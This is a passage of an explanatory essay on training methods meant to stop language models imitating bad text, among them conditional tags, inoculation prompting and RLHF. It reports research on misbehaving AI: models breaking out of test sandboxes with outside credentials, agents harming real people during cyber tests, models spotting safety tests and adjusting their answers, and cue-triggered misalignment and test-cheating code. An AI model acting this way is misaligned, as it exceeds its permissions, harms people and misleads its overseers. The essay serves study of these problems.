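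The base model gives abusive replies to 2% of requests for help. If a developer fine-tunes it on recipes, which contain no requests for help, the loss doesn't act directly on those replies, and any change in the rate of abuse is a side effect. If the developer instead fine-tunes it on polite replies to requests for help, none of the replies in the new data are abusive. The slope of the loss with respect to the score for abuse is then $0.02 - 0 = 0.02$, and each training step lowers the score. The old corpus contributes nothing to this slope, however large it was. The slope shrinks as abuse becomes rarer, to 0.001 when the rate reaches 0.1%, so the remaining abuse disappears slowly.

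A small amount of training on a specific behaviour can outweigh a much larger imitation dataset. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent with 103 million parameters to imitate 9,875 hours of human play in a video game. Players start the game by running to one of three launch pads. The agent reached all three in roughly the human proportions, but it reached a pad in only 56% of attempts. Fine-tuning on 300 good runs, 100 to each pad, raised the success rate to 89% and kept the mix of pads. The team then rewarded the agent for reaching one chosen pad, and after 9,600 attempts, or about a day of play, it went there consistently. The experiment used only one size of agent, which wrote no text, so it is not evidence about scale.

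### How larger models respond to correction

Early evidence mostly suggests that larger models are easier to correct. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple interventions help larger models more. The main intervention was a long prompt containing sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They also trained models to behave as if the prompt were always there, the method used in the Anthropic truthfulness result that Lin and colleagues reported. Learning to rank answers by quality worked much better than learning from good examples, and its advantage often increased with model size.

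In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured how preference training affects models' abilities. Their small models got much worse at a wide range of standard tests, a loss sometimes called an alignment tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before, or better.

Both studies are old, and their largest models are small by current standards. Their results are still evidence against the simplest version of the persistence claim, in which every increase in size makes bad habits harder to remove. They are also compatible with rebound, because a model that learns quickly from a few examples is easy to correct, which Bai and colleagues measured, and for the same reason easy to corrupt afterwards, which Ji and colleagues measured.

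In practice, how long a correction lasts depends on who can train the model again. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so its safety training lasts only until someone removes it. A company that keeps its weights private has more control, though its own later fine-tuning could accidentally weaken earlier corrections. A separate question is whether corrections last longer when developers build them into pretraining, through feedback or carefully chosen documents.

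### A newer model that stayed within its limits more often

More recent evidence comes from comparing successive commercial models. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic had tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment meant to isolate a model from everything outside it. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

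| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The difference between the last two models is too small to matter, but the fall from 39% is large, and it happened as the models became more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the intermediate version, reports that the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on tests of cyber skills. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

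This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a more powerful model must be harder to keep within limits, but it is weaker evidence about the cause of the fall. Anthropic changed many things between versions, and all these models had extensive post-training, so the fall could come from a better training signal, more of it, or training on similar situations. The result also covers only one kind of misbehaviour. In September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It did not lower the assessment after the better sandbox result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed outside commentary, tentatively agrees that "low" is right.

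### What a constant error rate costs

Even at a constant rate, mistakes cost more if people give models longer tasks and check them less.

METR measures the length of tasks by the time they take a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate this time for each task and then fit a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures. In its basic form, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

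$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and $h$ is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon counts human working time, and a model may need much less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about one hour. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

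METR (2026) wrote in March that the choice of tasks alone often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about human times and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

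Suppose a model makes one serious mistake per 100 hours of work, on average, and that a person reviews the work at regular intervals and catches every mistake. Between reviews, the model builds on whatever it got wrong. If $\lambda$ is the number of mistakes per hour and $H$ the number of hours between reviews, the share of work that the model does after a mistake nobody has caught is

$$1 - \frac{1-e^{-\lambda H}}{\lambda H} \approx \frac{\lambda H}{2}$$

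| Hours of work between reviews | Chance of at least one mistake | Share of work done after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| 27 | 23.7% | 12.4% |

The model makes ten mistakes per thousand hours in every row. Each mistake goes unnoticed for an average of half an hour with hourly reviews and about thirteen and a half hours with a review every 27 hours. To keep the share in the last column at 0.5% with the longer interval, developers would have to reduce mistakes to one per 2,700 hours.

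These numbers are invented, and the calculation is pessimistic because it ignores models' ability to notice and repair some of their own mistakes. But it also assumes that reviewers catch every mistake and do so in time. Some actions, such as deleting a database or sending an email, can't be undone at the next review, however soon it comes. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of its task.

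AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test of cyber skills in which AISI gave AI agents internet access. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, beyond anything the task called for. A program that only completes sentences, misbehaving at the same low rate, would have produced only unpleasant text. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

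People may not leave models alone for as long as the rise in horizons suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts extrapolated from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

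If Naam is right, the harm from each mistake is still growing, because internal task lengths grew too, but it is growing more slowly than benchmarks imply. Poor results on messy work may also keep people in some offices checking the models' work more often.

The same calculation applies to arithmetic mistakes, instructions planted in web pages and bugs copied from the corpus, so it isn't evidence against likelihood in particular.

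Task length strengthens the argument only in combination with the earlier premises. If likelihood training leaves a minimum rate of copied or invented errors, those errors do more damage as tasks get longer. More frequent review would also reduce the damage, but it would require some of the labour that the model was supposed to save.

### Tests that models recognise

All the evidence for improvement after training depends on tests, and recent models often recognise them. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI believes its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.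 When AISI tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in nearly every case whether it was in an alignment test, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

The ability to tell an artificial scenario from a real one is a natural result of better prediction. A larger model can use the same kind of cue that lets it tell hostile requests from ordinary ones. A file with an implausible date or a company with no customers may be enough for it to recognize that a scenario is artificial.

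The effect on a measured rate is easy to work out. Let $s$ be the share of test scenarios that a model recognises, $a$ its rate of misbehaviour in those, and $b$ its rate in the rest. The test measures

$$m = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

while the rate in real use is probably closer to $b$. For Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox, $m$ was 3.1%. In the worst case the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so $a = 0$ and $b = m/(1-s)$. If it recognised half the scenarios, $b$ would be 6.2%, still far below the 39% of Mythos 5. If it recognised 92% of them, $b$ would be 39%, and the whole improvement could be an effect of recognition.

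That worst case is unlikely to be the true one. A model can consider that a scenario might be a test without believing it, and may behave well for the same reasons either way. AISI's result also comes from different tests, so it cannot be used as the value of $s$ for the sandbox. Recognition could also raise the measured rate, if a model takes a weakened sandbox for a puzzle that it is supposed to break out of. But the direction and size of the error are hard to determine when a model raises the possibility of a test almost every time, because testers then have few cases without such suspicion for comparison.

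One remedy is to make tests more realistic, with consistent files and believable responses from tools. Another is to monitor models as they work. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and has other AI agents search for misbehaviour. Real work gives a model no test to recognise, though it may still suspect it is being tested. Such monitoring relies heavily on reading a model's actions and the reasoning it writes before acting. AISI found that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

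## Labelling, weighting and penalising the training text

A developer who wants to train a model on a corpus without teaching it to imitate the worst passages can score every passage and use the scores to change what the model learns from each one. The text stays as it is, and the model generates nothing during training. Because a corpus can contain billions of sentences, the scores nearly always come from a classifier that approximates human judgement.

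In 2023 Korbak and colleagues compared the main ways of using such scores. They split each document into segments (sentences in ordinary text, lines in code) and gave each segment $x^i$ a reward $r(x^i)$. For offensive language, the reward was minus the probability that the segment was toxic, so it ran from −1 to 0.

### Four ways to use a score

Conditional training puts a tag $c^i$ in front of each segment, "good" if its reward reaches a threshold and "bad" if it doesn't. The model then learns tags and text together by ordinary maximum likelihood:

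$$L_{\text{cond}} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(c^i, x^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i})$$

The model learns a separate distribution for the text that follows each tag. To sample only from the distribution for the good tag, the operator starts the output with that tag and blocks the bad one. The model still learns about grammar, facts and insults from the bad text.

Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary loss on good segments, but on bad ones it adds a penalty for every token $x_j$:

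$$-\alpha \sum_j \ln\big(1 - p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})\big)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty for an unwanted token is 0.22 nats if the model gives it a probability of 0.2, and 2.30 nats at a probability of 0.9. The slope of this penalty with respect to the token's score equals the token's probability $p$, so each training step lowers the score by less as the token becomes less probable.

The penalty also applies to the harmless words in a bad sentence. Suppose that at some point good text continues with "the" half the time and "a" the other half, while the 10% of text that is bad always continues with "the". The right probability of "the" for good text is 50%, but likelihood training on everything gives 55% and unlikelihood training gives 45%. Such distortions can add up because most insults consist largely of ordinary words.

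Reward-weighted regression keeps the likelihood loss and gives better segments more weight:

$$L_{\text{RWR}} = -\sum_i e^{\,r(x^i)/\beta}\,\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

Differences in reward matter more when $\beta$ is smaller. In the corpus where 90% of replies are polite, 8% rude and 2% abusive, rewards of 0, −0.5 and −1 give a target distribution of 94.2%, 5.1% and 0.8% when $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, polite replies make up 99.9% and abusive ones fall to about one in a million.

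Advantage-weighted regression subtracts an estimate $V$ of the reward expected at that point in the text from the actual reward $r$, so the weight becomes $e^{(r-V)/\beta}$. The model learns $V$ during the same training. With $\beta = 1$, a sentence with a 30% probability of toxicity has a weight of 1.35 in an angry forum thread, where the expected probability is 60%, and 0.78 in a polite one, where it is 5%. If $V$ depends only on the preceding text, subtracting it multiplies the weights of all possible continuations by the same factor, so it doesn't change which of them a flexible model should favour. The subtraction mainly stops training from neglecting contexts in which every continuation scores badly.

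### Mistakes in the labels

If the labels were perfect and applied to whole replies, conditional training, unlikelihood and deleting the bad text would all have the same target mix of replies. If only abuse were labelled bad, that mix would be 91.8% polite and 8.2% rude. Real classifiers make mistakes, which affect the methods differently.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 passages are bad, and a labeller catches 90% of the bad ones and passes 95% of the good ones. It tags 855 good passages and 10 bad ones as good. About 1.2% of the passages tagged good are therefore bad, and a model that matches its training text will produce bad passages at that rate after a good tag. To reduce the rate to 0.1% without mislabelling more good passages, the labeller would have to catch over 99% of the bad ones.

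The labeller also tags 45 good passages as bad, a third of the passages with that tag. If only 2% of the corpus were bad, nearly three quarters of the passages tagged as bad would be good. Filtering discards these mislabelled passages, and unlikelihood training teaches the model to avoid them. Conditional training keeps them, with the wrong tag, and the model can still learn from them, so false alarms should harm it least.

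A good tag doesn't cancel the effect of the rest of the prompt. Suppose a user writes something that is fifty times as common before bad text as before good text, and the labeller's mistakes don't depend on what the user wrote. The share of bad output then rises from 1.2% to 37% with a good tag, compared with a rise from 10% to 85% without tags.

### The comparison of 2023

Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, the recommended amount for that size under the scaling laws of the time. The text came from the Pile for the tasks on toxicity and personal information, and from public Python files for the task on code style. They scored 4,096 samples from each model with the same tools they had used to score the training text.

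Average toxicity was 0.0141 after likelihood training and 0.0011 after conditional training, about thirteen times lower. It was still falling when training ended. These scores are average probabilities from a toxicity classifier, so they measure how well the model learned that classifier's standard.

To check whether the methods made the models less capable, they measured each model's KL divergence from GPT-3, or from a Codex model for code. This measure favours likelihood training because GPT-3 was trained that way, so they also ran ordinary tests of ability.

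| Method | Unwanted content | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Lowest for toxicity and personal information, second lowest for code style | Matched likelihood training on language tests, but solved fewer programming problems |
| Filtering | Lowest or second lowest on every task | Largest rise in KL divergence for personal information and code style |
| Unlikelihood | Much lower for toxicity, slightly lower for the other two | Very poor at predicting the last word of a passage after toxicity training; worst at programming |
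| Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression | Slightly lower | Clearly worse than likelihood training |

For filtering, they dropped the documents with the lowest average reward and repeated the rest until they had used the same number of tokens. How much worse this made the model depended on the measure. The filtered code model drifted furthest from Codex, but it was the only one of these models to solve as many programming problems as the likelihood model when both had a hundred attempts at each problem.

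The poor results for weighted regression may be partly due to the settings. For toxicity, reward-weighted regression used $\beta = 1$, so even the most toxic sentence kept 37% of the weight of a harmless one. For personal information, the reward was minus the number of detected items per character, and $\beta$ was 10, so a 50-character sentence containing one name would have kept 99.8% of its weight. The team chose these values after trying others, so stronger weighting may have had worse side effects, but we can conclude little from the experiment about weighting in general.

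In an adversarial test, InstructGPT wrote prompts meant to provoke bad output from the models, using earlier successful prompts as examples, and repeated this for ten rounds. After the last round, the conditionally trained models still scored up to ten times better than the likelihood models on toxicity and personal information. Unlikelihood was by far the most robust method for toxicity and the least robust for personal information. Every method left weaknesses, and the scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

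### Early and late feedback

Korbak and colleagues then asked whether the tags had to be there from the beginning. They took models trained by likelihood on 50% or 90% of the data and switched to training with feedback for the rest. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags for the second half and 0.0023 with tags for the last tenth. A model with tags throughout took ten rounds of adversarial prompts to become as bad as a model with late tags was after one round.

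The paper is inconsistent about the size of the shortest run. It gives 3.3 billion tokens in the discussion of the results, 300 million in the description of the set-up, and 330 million in the captions. The 3.3 billion figure must be a mistake, since that is the size of the entire training set.

The experiment supports using more feedback, but it can't show that early feedback is better than the same amount of late feedback. The models with late tags were trained on only half or a tenth as many labelled tokens. They also had to learn two new tags, and their behaviour and abilities got noticeably worse during the first 100 million tokens after the switch, about a third of the shorter run. A fairer test would train two models on the same number of labelled tokens, one early in training and one late.

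All the models had 124 million parameters, so the comparison can't test the claim about scale either. It shows only that a very small model responded well to tags.

### Tags in larger models

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied the idea to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for safety on a scale from 0 to 5 and inserted a warning tag at random positions in the unsafe passages, so that the tags made up 5% of the length. They intended the model to learn to predict the tag wherever the text was becoming unsafe.

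They then used those predictions in a decoding method, SafeBeam, which keeps several partial answers at once and checks how likely the model is to produce the warning tag after each one. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, then keeps the most likely of the remaining answers.

Besides adding tags, the team rewrote unsafe text in an educational style, turned the worst of it into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and added moral lessons based on the same material. All the models then had the same safety fine-tuning and nearly always refused harmful requests afterwards. Differences between the models appeared when the team fine-tuned them again on harmless mathematics problems.

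| Pretraining method | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Original corpus | 38.8% |
| Only text with the safest score | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made matters slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Average scores on standard tests varied little, from 42.7% to 43.5%, whether models were trained on the original corpus, the safest text alone, the version with rewritten text or the version with moral lessons.

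With tags added only during fine-tuning, the success rate after the mathematics training was about 30%, compared with about 8% for tags in pretraining. This agrees with the 2023 result, at more than ten times the model size. Both comparisons have the same weakness, which is that pretraining also supplied many more tagged examples than fine-tuning did.

Tags can also come after the text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after every passage of up to 100 words, and ended the document after the first "unsafe" one. A model trained this way labels each passage it generates and stops if the label is "unsafe". Maini and colleagues needed a special decoding method partly because their randomly placed tags could appear before the content they warned about.

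Li and colleagues also built an artificial world of texts about which drugs cause which effects, to test whether training on safe text is enough to prevent harmful answers. Saying that a drug causes heart failure counts as safe, because patients ask about side effects, but telling someone which drug to use to cause heart failure counts as harmful. The team trained small models on the safe statements and then tried to get the harmful answers out of them.

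| Method | Harmful answers when the attacker writes the first word | Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the harmful statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewriting them as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Deleting them and adding regular verdicts | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The models could evidently work out the reverse of a fact they had learned. Deleting every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%, compared with 75.0% with verdicts. The world is very simple and its definition of harm is exact, so the percentages don't carry over to real models. The example still shows how a model can learn something unwanted from text in which every sentence is acceptable.

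The team trained models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters on real text. Using verdicts in both pretraining and post-training gave the lowest rates of successful attack at every size. But among models trained with verdicts only in post-training, the larger ones were much better at recognising unsafe text, which narrowed the gap with models that had verdicts in both stages. For this skill at least, larger models seem to need early labels less, the opposite of what the argument about scale implies. Li and colleagues suggest that for large models, labelling only the later part of the corpus may be enough.

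How well these methods protect a model depends on who controls it. The figures for fine-tuning attacks apply when the provider mixes a few of its own examples into the attacker's data and prompts the model to begin with a verdict. Without these measures, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7% to 79.5% after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

### A control outside the text

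A tag in the prompt has to compete with all the other text there. Let $u$ be the context, $w$ a possible next token, and $k$ the kind of text that is coming, such as an encyclopedia entry or a forum post. A likelihood model's prediction is then an average over the kinds:

$$P(w \mid u) = \sum_k P(k \mid u)\, P(w \mid k, u)$$

Whoever writes the context can change $P(k \mid u)$, the probability of each kind, as the hostile user did in the example with the good tag.

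Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, therefore supply $k$ through a separate part of the model. The part that processes the text can read from it but not write to it. They replaced the two tags of 2023 with 844 features derived from the internal activity of another language model, Gemma 3 4B. During training, their 3-billion-parameter model received a list of features present in the next passage and some that were absent. They also spliced documents together so that the previous text was less useful for predicting what came next, which strengthened the incentive to use the features.

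They tested the control by steering models towards a concept while another model added text to the prompt meant to remove it. Their model kept 92% of its original concept score, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steered by an ordinary instruction, kept 26%. Pythia 2.8B, an older model of similar size, kept 85% after fine-tuning on the same steered conversations. This means much of the gap with Qwen came from training in how to follow the control. A stronger attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, showed a clearer difference between Pythia and the new model, defeating 21 of 47 concepts in Pythia and 2 of 37 in the new model.

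The concepts came from a general steering benchmark, so these tests measure control, and the model might do worse when someone tries to extract dangerous information. An attacker who could write directly into the model's internal layers removed most of the steering. The model also scored slightly worse than Pythia on most standard tests and far worse than Qwen, which was trained on over twenty times as much text.

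Labelling also took a lot of computation. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues expected it to take little compared with pretraining, since a small classifier is enough. Castillo and colleagues used 5 to 10% of their computation on it, but the share was that low only because they trained on the same text nearly ten times. They estimate that labelling fresh text for the whole run would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

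### Inoculation prompting

Developers can use inoculation prompting when a dataset teaches a bad habit along with a useful skill and they can't separate the two. They add an instruction to the training prompts asking for the bad habit, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. Two papers introduced the method in October 2025.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

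Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so the model is under less pressure to change in general. The mathematics of likelihood supports this, because the slope of the loss with respect to a training token's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.05, the slope is −0.95, and training pushes the model strongly towards that word. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.9, the slope is only −0.1.

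The team also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour in three datasets. The models still learned the narrow behaviour because the instruction described general malice.

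In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four kinds of flawed training data. In one experiment, the data were solutions to programming problems, and every solution cheated by returning the answer that the visible test expected. They trained a base model, Qwen 2 7B, on these solutions with instructions to write code that only passes that test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, probably because it had learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions without learning to cheat.

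The wording of the instruction matters. In a test of sycophancy, telling the model to "respond" rather than "behave" as if the user's solution were right removed much of the benefit. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which brought out more of the bad behaviour before training usually worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But some instructions worked on the Qwen base model even though none had made it cheat before training, so lower surprise may be only part of the explanation.

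Inoculation resembles conditional training in which the tag for bad text is written in ordinary English. One instruction can cover a whole dataset, so each sentence doesn't need a score, but somebody must know what is wrong with the data. If they are mistaken, it doesn't seem to do much harm. On data without the bad behaviour, the instructions caused no significant loss of performance on the task, though in one of two tests the model became worse at following instructions.

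### Behaviour hidden behind a cue

Tags and inoculation instructions teach the model to connect bad behaviour with a mark or context, so the right cue may still produce the behaviour. This objection applies most directly to conditional training, which deliberately trains the model to write bad text after a tag that marks text as bad. Anyone who can download the model can supply that tag.

Accidental cues are a greater worry because the developer doesn't know what they are. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for them after three common treatments for emergent misalignment: mixing bad data with good, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation.

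GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of general questions, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. The answers were about life in general, and only their format resembled the training data.

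Later training on good data worked much better. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers close to 0% of the time without the Python format and 0.41% of the time with it.

The most worrying results came from inoculation. One dataset contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, all in an unusual format. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in that format. The team then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the behaviour in nine of them when the instruction was absent, but those nine called themselves Hitler almost every time when it was present.

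An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought out the behaviour at substantial rates, as did "When roleplaying, be funny!". Rates varied greatly between training runs, from 0% to 90% for the second instruction. A different inoculation instruction suppressed the behaviour in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on the wording, and a developer can't easily predict which other words will act as cues.

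One reply is that raw likelihood is no safer. A model trained to imitate untagged bad text also produces it in response to suitable cues, and sometimes without them. Dubiński and colleagues say that the treatments often eliminate misbehaviour in ordinary use and can reduce it when a cue is present, but they warn against trusting tests that contain no cues. They didn't test sentence-by-sentence tagging during pretraining, so their results count against conditional training only by analogy. A company that serves a conditionally trained model itself can set the probability of the bad tag to zero, but it can't do this for a cue it hasn't discovered.

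Another reply is to supply the bad behaviour in a form users can't type. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to produce the bad behaviour. They attach it to the model and freeze it while a second adapter learns from the mixed data, then discard the first. The basic version left fewer and weaker unexpected cues than inoculation prompting. It also suppressed behaviour that no prompt could bring out beforehand, such as writing in a cipher the model had never seen.

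The basic adapter also suppressed more of the useful behaviour than inoculation prompting did. A more elaborate version kept more of the useful behaviour but left several unexpected cues. Across nine tests, the adapters gave the best observed trade-offs, but Riché and colleagues say the confidence intervals are too wide to tell how large the improvement is.

The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation instruction that asked for them. When another model had written the answers, repeating the instruction after training led to misaligned replies to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself, the rate was 11.6%, and harmless or opposite instructions had no observed effect. Using self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

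In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind the training answers also cut misaligned replies from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning may have included an explanation that the user wanted a wrong answer, making the model less likely to associate the lies with a bad character.

These two results may explain why inoculation has worked better in practice than in the experiment with Hitler's biography. Dubiński and colleagues report that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model reasons before answering and learns from its own attempts. Inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from cheating on programming tasks by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. Those tests left out the inoculation instruction, so they don't show how the model behaves when given the instruction again. When MacDiarmid's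 team instead added the instruction to finished attempts and fine-tuned a model on them, misalignment remained, especially when the model worked as an agent.

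## Rewarding the model's own output

Tags, weights and penalties can only act on existing passages, but a model also writes sentences that don't appear in any corpus. In the invented world of birthdays, the model produced false dates even though its training text contained none, so a classifier scoring that text would have found nothing to penalise. To correct such errors, a developer can let the model answer prompts, score its answers, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

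Suppose a model has learned from the corpus in which 2% of replies are abusive. Likelihood training stops changing the model once it too is abusive 2% of the time. Now give each reply it writes a reward of 0 for abuse and 1 for anything else. The slope of the expected reward with respect to an option's raw score is

$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is the option's probability under the model, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the model's average reward. For abuse this is $0.02 \times (0 - 0.98) = -0.0196$, so training for reward lowers the score of abusive replies. The corpus share $q_i$, which pulled abuse back up to 2% in likelihood training, does not appear in the formula.

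*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A useful model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. Reward training changes the meaning of an answer's probability from how often people write that answer to how often the model should give it.

The factor $p_i$ is a limitation because training on samples scores only what the model writes. It pushes less against an unwanted output as that output becomes rarer, and it cannot reward a good answer that the model never produces. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between learning from supplied text (off-policy) and from the model's own output (on-policy). Supplied text can show a model things it would not yet reliably write, while its own output shows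 how it behaves after its own earlier words, including the slightly odd ones that cause long texts to drift.

### Learning from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to reward a model's output. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI began with ordinary likelihood training on demonstrations of good responses, written by a team of 40 contractors and covering about 13,000 prompts.

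The contractors then compared answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked several answers that models had written. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model. Such a model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number. If people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)$$

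If the reward model gives the preferred answer a reward of 1.5 and the other 0.5, it assigns a 73% probability to that preference, and the loss is 0.31. With the two rewards swapped, the loss is 1.31.

In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) used the scores to adjust the language model. In the earlier summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues, the reward model scored the whole summary rather than its individual words. A second network estimated the expected score, so that training could favour summaries that scored higher than expected.

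The language model does not receive the reward model's score alone. Let $p_0$ be the model before this stage and $p_\theta$ the model now. For an answer $y$, the full reward is

$$R(y) = r(y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

If the model has become ten times as likely to give an answer as it was at the start, and $\beta = 0.2$, the second term subtracts 0.46 from the reward for that answer. Averaged over the model's answers, this term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the new model from the old one. According to Stiennon and colleagues, it discourages the model from settling on a single kind of answer and keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

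Developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the new model's answers, training a new reward model and updating the language model again. OpenAI did this to some extent, but most of its comparisons came from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

People preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT, which has 175 billion parameters, to answers from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When an answer was supposed to use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made something up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

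One limitation of InstructGPT still applies to any reward based on human ratings. Ouyang and colleagues write that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the others did. This suggests that the result did not depend heavily on individual labellers' quirks, but it is weaker evidence that the preference extends to groups of people whom OpenAI had not hired.

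### What the KL penalty aims for

The penalised objective has an exact solution. If we leave out the prompt, the objective is

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

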